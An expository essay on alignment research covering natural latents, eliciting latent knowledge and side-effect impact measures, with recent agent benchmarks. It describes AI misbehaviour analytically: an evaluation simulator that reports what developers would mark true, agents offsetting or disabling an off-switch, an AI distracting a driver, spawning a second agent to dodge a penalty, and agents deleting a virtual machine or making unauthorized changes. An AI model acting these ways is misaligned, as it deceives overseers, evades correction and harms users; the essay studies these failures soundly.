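Suppose half of a mint's coins land heads 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Someone picks a coin and flips it in two batches of 1,000. Given the kind of coin, the batches are independent. Either batch is enough to identify the kind, since the chance that the less likely side comes up at least half the time is below one in a trillion. The kind of coin is therefore very nearly an exact natural latent. A person might think of it as "favors heads", while an AI might store the number of heads in the first batch or the distribution of metal in the coin. If the batches are independent given what the AI stores, then what it stores also determines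 the kind of coin, almost without error.

Wentworth and Lorell's example uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Suppose Alice's latent is the side that comes up more often in the first batch of flips, and Bob's is the exact bias. The first batch determines Alice's latent. The same side usually comes up more often in the second batch unless the coin is nearly fair, so the second batch alone leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Alice's latent, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single fair flip.

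The theorem has a version for such approximate cases. Let ε_med be the dependence, in bits, that remains between the two parts given Bob's latent, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that either part leaves. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is then at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the example, this is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch leaves no uncertainty, so a more careful count gives 0.058 bits. Bob can therefore nearly always work out which side came up more often.

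Alice can't translate in the other direction, because "mostly heads" covers both a 60% bias and a 90% bias. Her latent doesn't satisfy mediation for the same reason. Even given "mostly heads", a large majority of heads in one batch makes a large majority in the other more likely.

The exact bias isn't quite a natural latent either. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows that someone who has seen one long batch learns roughly half a bit more about the bias from the other, however long the batches are. The second batch doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds half a bit of information. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* (2024) uses the bias only "to reasonable precision", and either batch is enough to estimate it that precisely. But rounding leaves the batches slightly dependent, and the two batches may give different rounded values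 if the bias is near a rounding boundary.

The half-bit figure uses a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that one part of the data add nothing about the latent once the other is known. This allows the latent to contain random noise of its own. Lorell (2026) gives a computer-checked proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* that whenever a latent meets the weaker conditions with some total error, a function of the data meets the strict conditions with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Later proofs cut the factor to 96. With that factor, a total error of 0.01 bits under the weaker conditions guarantees only that the error under the strict conditions is at most 0.96 bits, so the result is mainly useful for latents that meet the weaker conditions almost exactly.

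### When the conditions fail

Suppose two sensors report whether a room is occupied. Each reads "yes" half the time, and they disagree in 10% of cases. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) does the calculation for a pair like this. The readings share 0.531 bits of information, but there is no natural latent. Every combination of readings sometimes occurs, so any quantity that can be computed exactly from either reading alone must be a constant. The simplest variable that makes the readings independent carries 0.873 bits about them, which is more than they share.

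A person might assume that the room is occupied half the time and that each sensor independently errs 5.3% of the time. An AI might instead treat the first sensor's reading as the basic variable and the second reading as a copy with a 10% error rate. Each pair of readings has the same probability under both models. But occupancy is not a function of the AI's variable, because the room is empty 5.3% of the time when the first sensor reads "yes", and nothing in the AI's model distinguishes those cases from the rest.

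The two models also make opposite causal predictions. If someone tampers with the first sensor, the AI's model predicts that the second will change too, and the person's model predicts that it won't. An experiment would show which prediction is right, but the theorem assumes only that the models agree about data collected without tampering.

More sensors would also help. With 100 sensors, each independently wrong 5.3% of the time, either half of the readings would be enough to infer occupancy almost with certainty. The first reading would no longer explain why the other 99 tend to agree. Occupancy would be very close to an exact natural latent, and an AI would need variables that determine occupancy to explain the agreement.

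A small amount of noise matters less. If the second sensor copies the first 99% of the time and gives a random reading the other 1%, there is again no exact natural latent, but the first sensor's reading is an approximate one, with an error of only 0.045 bits.

The problem is more serious when two agents agree only approximately about the data, because their natural latents can then be very different. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives the example of two agents considering a channel for million-bit messages. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, which is little for a million-bit message, yet one agent's natural latent is the entire message and the other's is empty.

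A single transmission would show which of them is right, so the example is only weak evidence that people and AIs with similar experience will diverge in this way. But it does rule out a general guarantee based on that measure of distance. If an AI predicts much better than people, the theorem applies only to the parts of the world where the AI and people predict equally well.

Redundancy also fails for many of the variables that make the pointers problem hard. Neither a friend's smile nor their tone of voice determines whether they are happy. A commenter in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

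### The weather reporter

An AI that has read enough text probably knows what people mean by "happy" or "sunny". But even if its variables can be translated into these terms, its developers still have to get it to answer in them. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. They asked how to train a capable AI to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe.

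In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues use the example of an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same reports, so they can check an answer about temperature. They have no measurement of sunshine, so they can reward an answer about it based only on their own best guess.

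An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's own model and observations. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and makes the wrong call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations settle the question. Developers might therefore reward true answers wherever they can recognize them and hope that the AI will also be honest elsewhere.

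To see how the plan can fail, suppose the developers assume that warm days are sunny. This is correct on calm days, but in this region strong winds bring both warm air and cloud. All the training days are calm, but the AI has learned about the wind from other data.

| Day | Sky | Developers' judgment | Answer of an AI that reports the sky | Answer of an AI that predicts the developers' judgment |
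|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: warm, calm | sunny | sunny | sunny | sunny |
| Training: cold, calm | cloudy | cloudy | cloudy | cloudy |
| Later: warm, windy | cloudy | sunny | cloudy | sunny |

Both AIs earn the full reward on every training day because the developers never make a mistake on those days. "Say what is true" and "say what the developers would mark true" are different goals, but they lead to the same answers throughout training. A reward that depends only on answers is therefore the same for both goals, and adding more calm days won't change that. Friedl and colleagues call the AI in the last column an evaluation simulator.

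Their impossibility theorem generalizes the example. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, and the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. Then training may produce an evaluation simulator, so no such method is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback.

Adding windy days to the training data would make matters worse, because the developers would mark the correct answer wrong. Under some technical conditions, including that the answers don't affect the weather, every fully capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. Only predictable mistakes have this effect. If the developers marked a random 10% of answers incorrectly, the correct answer would still earn the reward 90% of the time and remain the best answer.

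The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods find some solutions more readily than others. They might favor honesty, because an evaluation simulator has to model the developers as well as the weather. But "warm means sunny" is a simpler rule than the true one, so they might equally favor the simulator, and the developers can't tell from the rewards which has happened.

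Latent variables sometimes become observable. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a sunshine recorder would let the developers train on windy days with correct feedback. The theorem would still apply to any other question they would get wrong outside training.

### What access to the AI's internals could add

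Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about whether a person's variable is a function of the AI's variables, while Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem is about whether training makes the AI's answers follow that function. Wentworth and Lorell allow the person's and the AI's latent variables to differ completely, as long as their predictions and their division of the data agree. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers share all their variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, so solving the pointers problem would not remove the impossibility.

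The weather example shows why both difficulties can occur together. Suppose two satellites also record the region, and the AI can interpret their raw data but the developers can't. If each recording is enough to determine whether the sun was shining, and sunshine explains why the recordings agree, then sunshine is a natural latent, and an AI that can account for the agreement has variables that determine whether the sun was shining. But the AI can also work out the developers' judgment from the temperature. On training days, sunshine and the developers' judgment always have the same value, so the conditions for a natural latent can't distinguish them. Garrabrant's theory had the same problem with David's report and Edward's preference.

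On windy days, the satellites show cloud while the developers judge the sky to be "sunny", so the recordings don't determine that judgment, and the judgment doesn't explain why the recordings agree. The conditions now favor sunshine as the variable, without anyone having to label the sky.

The impossibility theorem covers only training that depends on behavior, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability-based feedback as future work. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) proposes using natural latents to translate between a network's internals and a person's model. Researchers could look in the AI's activations for a variable that both satellite recordings determine, then change it and see whether the AI's answer about sunshine changes.

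The developers would need windy days for this too, because a map trained only on calm days can't distinguish sunshine from the developers' judgment. They don't know what the sky was like on the windy days, but they know what they would have said, so they can look for a variable that matches their judgment on calm days and differs from it on windy ones. Many variables will do that, so they still need the satellite test to choose among them.

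Even a variable that passes might not be one the AI uses. A flexible enough map could compute sunshine from satellite data stored in the activations, and a parasite feature could make sunshine appear to control the answer. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees only that the AI's variables determine sunshine. The network still might not store sunshine in a form that a simple map can find.

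## Measuring side effects

If developers can't translate everything people care about into an AI's variables, they could instead have the AI change as little as possible while it does its task. An impact measure quantifies how much the AI has changed the world, and developers subtract it from the reward. They hope this will protect attributes that the reward omits, without having to list them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

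r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

The first term is the reward for the task. In the second, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state the designer compares it with, d is a deviation measure of how far apart the two are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A robot should then go around a vase even if walking through it would save a second, because the penalty outweighs the time saved. It should still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

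### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if only the agent changes the world, but otherwise the agent has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would make the starting state unreachable, so the agent takes it off the belt before the customer can eat it.

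The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for letting it happen. This baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. To avoid this penalty, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

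*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. This baseline penalizes each action only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that falls off a belt two steps after the agent puts it there, the designer has to compare how the world would develop from the actual and baseline states if the agent did nothing further.

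Some offsetting is useful, though. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to decide which effects the agent may undo. It should preserve whatever the completed task causes, such as the rescued vase staying whole, but it may undo anything else. The baseline then depends on the graph, and therefore on which variables the graph includes.

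### Choosing a deviation measure

Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. Undiscounted reachability is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from x to y. Discounted reachability gives less weight to states that take longer to reach.

One possible deviation measure is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), which is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. This takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over all states:

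d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where S is the set of all states and the sum runs over every state x in it.

Turner and colleagues measure changes in what the agent could achieve rather than in which states it could reach. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), needs a list of auxiliary goals, each a reward function of its own. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

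Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here R is the task reward, and dividing by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) removes the effect of the auxiliary goals' units.

Relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP also counts gains so that it can penalize an agent for avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, then disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve compared with the baseline, and a measure that counts only losses gives no penalty for that. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing every gain may also make an agent worse at making changes people want.

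### The vase and the floor

Suppose a robot can reach its goal only by breaking a vase or by scuffing a floor. Both kinds of damage are permanent. The task reward is the same either way, so the robot's choice depends only on its side-effect penalty, which is undiscounted relative reachability. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach every state.

The designer might record the floor in detail, as clean or marked with one of nine scuff patterns, and a scuffed floor keeps its pattern permanently. With two values for the vase and ten for the floor, there are 20 states. Breaking the vase makes 10 states unreachable, since the vase can no longer be intact. Scuffing the floor makes 18 unreachable, leaving only the existing pattern with the vase intact or broken.

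| What the state records | States | Still reachable after breaking | Cost of breaking | Still reachable after scuffing | Cost of scuffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vase and nine scuff patterns | 20 | 10 | .5 | 2 | .9 |
| The vase, and whether the floor is clean or scuffed | 4 | 2 | .5 | 2 | .5 |
| The vase only | 2 | 1 | .5 | 2 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase in the first row, is indifferent in the second and scuffs the floor in the third. With k scuff patterns, the penalty for scuffing is k/(k + 1). If the state also recorded m different ways for the vase to shatter, the penalty for breaking it would be m/(m + 1). The penalty therefore depends on how many kinds of damage the designer chose to distinguish, which has nothing to do with how bad the damage is.

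The usual tests for a good choice of variables don't help choose among these three models. Merging the nine scuff patterns into "scuffed" is sound if they all have the same effects on other variables. Dropping the floor altogether is also legitimate if it affects no other variable. All three models correctly predict the effects of every intervention they can express. They differ in their number of states, which a causal abstraction doesn't have to preserve.

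Recombining the variables does not change relative reachability. For example, replacing "floor clean" with "vase and floor are in the same condition" only relabels the same four states.

### Meaningful variables and weights on states

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose describing the world with a huge number of coarse but meaningful variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on all the variables. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any such class of worlds:

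max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

where V_w lists the values of the variables in world w, X means that the AI is switched on, and ¬X that it is not.

For the vase and the floor, this penalty no longer depends on the number of scuff patterns. If the AI is off, the vase is intact and the floor is clean with probability 1. If the AI breaks the vase or scuffs the floor, that probability falls to 0, so the penalty for either action is 1. The penalty for doing both is also 1, so the AI now has no reason to prefer one action to the other, or to stop after one. If the floor is not among the variables, there is still no penalty for scuffing it.

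A penalty that counts changed variables would grow with the damage, but it would also depend on how the same facts are combined into variables. With "vase intact" and "floor clean" as the variables, breaking the vase changes one variable, and so does scuffing the floor. If "vase and floor both undamaged or both damaged" replaces "floor clean", breaking the vase changes both variables and scuffing the floor changes one. If it replaces "vase intact" instead, breaking the vase changes one variable and scuffing the floor changes both.

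Armstrong and Levinstein were thinking about much larger effects than these. They want to measure so many different variables that a powerful AI can't take over the world without disturbing some of them, and for that purpose the exact choice matters little. This is a good answer for sweeping changes, but it doesn't make every set of variables safe. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses an AI that measures impact by the movement of large physical objects. Such an AI might calculate that its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years, and killing every human would be a trivial change by comparison.

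Someone therefore has to decide which variables are meaningful. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases 20 kg of oxygen and another releases 10 kg of poison. The controller picks the second because it releases less mass. Total mass is a merged variable, like total cholesterol, and increasing the penalty only makes the controller more likely to choose the poison, until the penalty is high enough that the plant shuts down. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced AI may change its own representation of the world to make better predictions, and its designers would then no longer control how finely it divides the world into variables.

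As another remedy, Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, since people care about reaching some states much more than others. An obvious way to make the 20-state model agree with the 4-state model is to divide the weight of each scuffed state equally among the nine patterns it covers. Each of the two clean states then has a weight of 1/4, and each of the 18 scuffed states 1/36. The penalty for breaking the vase is still .5, but the penalty for scuffing is now 1 − 2/36, or about .94, which is further from .5 than before. It counts the loss of the clean floor and also of the eight scuff patterns the robot didn't make, even though nobody wanted those patterns.

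A designer who cares more about the vase could weight every state with an intact vase r times as heavily as the same state with a broken one. The penalty for breaking is then r/(r + 1) and the penalty for scuffing is still .9, so the robot spares the vase if r is above 9. With 99 scuff patterns, r would have to be above 99. The right weights therefore depend on the encoding, and the designer has to set them again whenever it changes. In the model without a floor, no weights can produce a penalty for scuffing. Krakovna and colleagues think people's feedback could supply the weights, but this would bring back the difficulties of learning a reward from preferences.

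### Attainable goals instead of states

Turner once wanted an impact measure to give roughly the same result however the agent represents the world. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, published online as TurnTrout (2019), Turner argues that it is a mistake to compare states of the world at all. Losing your keys or being locked in a room changes very little about which objects exist, but it feels like a big deal because it affects your ability to get what you want. On this view, a person's description of the world can be almost anything, as long as it can represent what the person cares about.

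The vase and floor example supports part of this claim. Let the auxiliary goals be "have an intact vase" and "have a clean floor", each worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it and 0 if not. Breaking the vase or scuffing the floor makes one of the two goals unachievable, so each action gets a penalty of .5 after scaling. The penalties are the same with 20 states as with 4, because the clean floor goal doesn't distinguish between scuff patterns. They differ only in the model without a floor, which fails Turner's condition because it can't represent that goal.

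However, the result now depends on the list of goals. If the designer adds "display flowers in the vase" and "sell the vase", the penalty is 3/4 for breaking the vase and 1/4 for scuffing the floor. With one goal for the vase and three for the floor, the penalties are swapped. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using those tasks as auxiliary goals when it takes on a more ambitious task. The agent would be careful about whatever its earlier training happened to cover.

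Turner and colleagues also tried random auxiliary goals, which would spare the designer from choosing the goals. But a random goal still has to be a function of something, and they used the states. Suppose each goal gives every state an independent random value between 0 and 1, and the robot can collect the value of the best state it can still reach. If it can reach n states, the best value is n/(n + 1) on average. With many random goals, the scaled penalties are as follows.

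| What the state records | Average attainable value after doing nothing | After breaking | After scuffing | Cost of breaking | Cost of scuffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vase and nine scuff patterns | 20/21 | 10/11 | 2/3 | .05 | .30 |
| The vase, and whether the floor is clean or scuffed | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 | .17 | .17 |
| The vase only | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | .25 | 0 |

Turner and colleagues criticize an older measure, which tracks how much control an agent has over the future, for being too sensitive to how one encodes the agent's actions. Their own measure uses random auxiliary goals, which are similarly sensitive to how one encodes the states.

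Choosing the goals by hand avoids this, but Wentworth noted in a comment on TurnTrout's post that it runs into the pointers problem, because people's goals are functions of variables in their own model of the world. If the AI preserves people's ability to reach outcomes they would believe are good, anything that lets them deceive themselves counts as preserving it. If the AI preserves their ability to reach outcomes that really are good, it is unclear what it should preserve for someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

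If the goal is for the owner to believe that the floor is clean, the robot can scuff it and cover the mark with a rug without penalty. Turner accepted this point and added the case of a person who will soon realize they are about to drive off a cliff. Realizing this would lower their estimate of what they can achieve, so an AI that protects the estimate has a reason to distract them. Turner replied that the definitions are not yet good enough to use as an explicit objective. AUP instead penalizes an agent for large changes in its own abilities, in the hope that this will keep it from taking away other people's.

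That changes whose goals count, and it opens a loophole that Naiff and Goel discuss. If an agent gets a penalty for becoming more capable, it can build a second agent and let that one become capable instead, because the penalty covers only what the first agent can do.

### What counts as doing nothing

The penalties so far depend on the vase staying intact and the floor staying clean if the robot does nothing. Suppose instead that the robot is already holding the vase. It can drop the vase or set it down on a heavy stand that scuffs the floor. The state includes only whether the vase is intact and whether the floor is clean, and the baseline is stepwise inaction.

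If "doing nothing" means holding still, dropping the vase and scuffing the floor each have a penalty of .5, as before. But if it means cutting power to the motors, the vase also breaks in the baseline, so dropping it has a penalty of 0. From that baseline, the robot could reach two states, a broken vase with a clean floor and a broken vase with a scuffed one. Setting the vase down scuffs the floor, which puts the first state out of reach. Saving the vase therefore has a penalty of .25, and a robot that minimizes the penalty will drop it.

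Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. They suggest a baseline such as following the road, but acknowledge that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues add that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same flaw if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. Experts can sometimes specify a safe default by hand, but this takes time.

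The comparison with how the world would develop afterwards also depends on what the agent is assumed to do. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent assumed to do nothing after its current action can plan to jump but not to land. They prefer to assume that the agent continues with its current policy.

Armstrong and Levinstein define doing nothing as the AI never switching on. They imagine that the signal that switches it on has to pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Even this baseline is not entirely clear, since the designers would probably try again, and the AI would have to ignore that possibility. They also compare probabilities instead of two particular courses of events, because almost any action changes the details of the future. If an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a close election, the effect is huge, but nobody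 could have predicted it, so it hardly changes the probabilities.

Measured impact also depends on what the baseline assumes about other agents. In another example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser and another supplies the vertical one. Each AI measures its impact assuming that the other is off. The laser would then miss, so each AI rates its own impact as almost zero, although together they save the planet. Armstrong and Levinstein propose this as a way to get useful work out of low-impact AIs, but they warn that a series of such AIs could together do great damage in the same way.

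### Experiments in grid worlds

The early experiments tested these choices in small simulated grid worlds that an agent moves around. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes each and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the behavior the designer wants and 0 is the unsafe behavior. The table shows the results for discounted relative reachability. In the third grid world, the agent has to push a box out of the way and should avoid pushing it into a corner, where the box would be stuck.

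| World | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | .8 | 0 | high | high |
| Vase on a belt | .98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box near a corner | 0 | high | high | high |

In two of the three worlds, an agent with the wrong baseline did much worse than one with no penalty. Unreachability scored 0 on the box with every baseline, because moving the box in either direction is irreversible and so incurs the maximum penalty.

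Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability in five grid worlds. With a model of its world for predicting delayed effects, the AUP agent behaved as intended in all five. Relative reachability, which they ran with the inaction baseline, failed in two, disabling an off-switch in one and putting a rescued vase back on the belt in the other. Variants of AUP with the inaction baseline or with a penalty only for losses failed in the same way, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The experiments therefore support the stepwise baseline and the absolute value, but provide little evidence on whether to compare attainable goals or states.

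The success of random goals is more surprising. Turner and colleagues used 30 random goals by default, but five were enough to prevent side effects. They take this as evidence that an agent able to achieve one goal can usually achieve others. They may be right, but the result may also depend on the designers' choice of variables. The grid world's states contain little besides the positions of the agent and the box, so they already exclude irrelevant details such as scuff patterns.

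Designers also need to choose the strength of the penalty, λ, carefully. In these experiments, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task if finishing ended the episode, because it would then lose every auxiliary goal. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if designers start with a strong penalty and reduce it until the agent does something useful, the agent could go from doing nothing to being dangerous in a single step.

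### Side effects in current agents

Language model agents now have access to people's files, email and cloud accounts, so they can cause side effects outside grid environments. In tests for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which gave agents the tools of real online services, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine, which can't be undone. Recent benchmarks mostly measure such damage by listing in advance what an agent may change, instead of using a general formula.

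*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects in 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorized. All other changes the agent made count as side effects, except for a few bookkeeping changes. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage is authorized to send the reply but not to comment on the linked internal ticket.

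Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, the agents achieved the user's goal 89.2% of the time and made an unauthorized change 15.2% of the time. Among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. A model's success rate is a poor guide to how often it makes unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

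These figures depend on what the researchers counted as a side effect. In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous, as when a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan and there are two such emails. The agent should ask which one, so the researchers authorized no changes, and any action counts as a side effect. Without these tasks, the share of successful runs with a side effect falls from 12.8% to 4.1%. A run that leaves one stray comment also counts the same in the headline rate as a run that cancels a whole series of meetings, much as one broken vase counts the same as a hundred under unreachability. The benchmark does record separately whether anyone outside the organization would see the change, and in about half of the cases someone would.

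Listing the permitted side effects solves the baseline problem, because nobody has to imagine what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It also makes the vase-and-floor problem easy if the user has said that scuffs are fine. But someone has to write a list for every task and decide how finely to divide its items.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) shows that a coding agent can look careful or careless depending on which side effects are measured. Agents rarely changed the code's public interfaces, with violation rates almost always below 5%. But the worst agents made unintended changes inside functions in 59% of coding tasks, and left behind unrequested test scripts or drafts in 79% of tasks that involved the wider computer system.

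Other benchmarks score side effects by whether they matter. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) excludes trivial outcomes with no credible consequence for safety, data or the user's control. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent gets the top score for avoiding collateral damage if it broke nothing "valuable or necessary". *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) rates a harmless formatting error at 0, closing an application by accident at 50 and deleting critical files at 100, based partly on how hard the effect is to reverse. All of these would let a judge treat nine scuff patterns as one minor blemish. This relies on the judge's knowledge of what people value, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

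Developers' own reports describe uneven progress. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorized transactions, in realistic tests of browsing and professional work. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions, but found that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes took them. These findings are hard to compare because some concern exceeding the user's intent and others concern destructive actions. A coding agent may rewrite more than the user asked for without destroying anything, or make only one change that deletes the wrong file.
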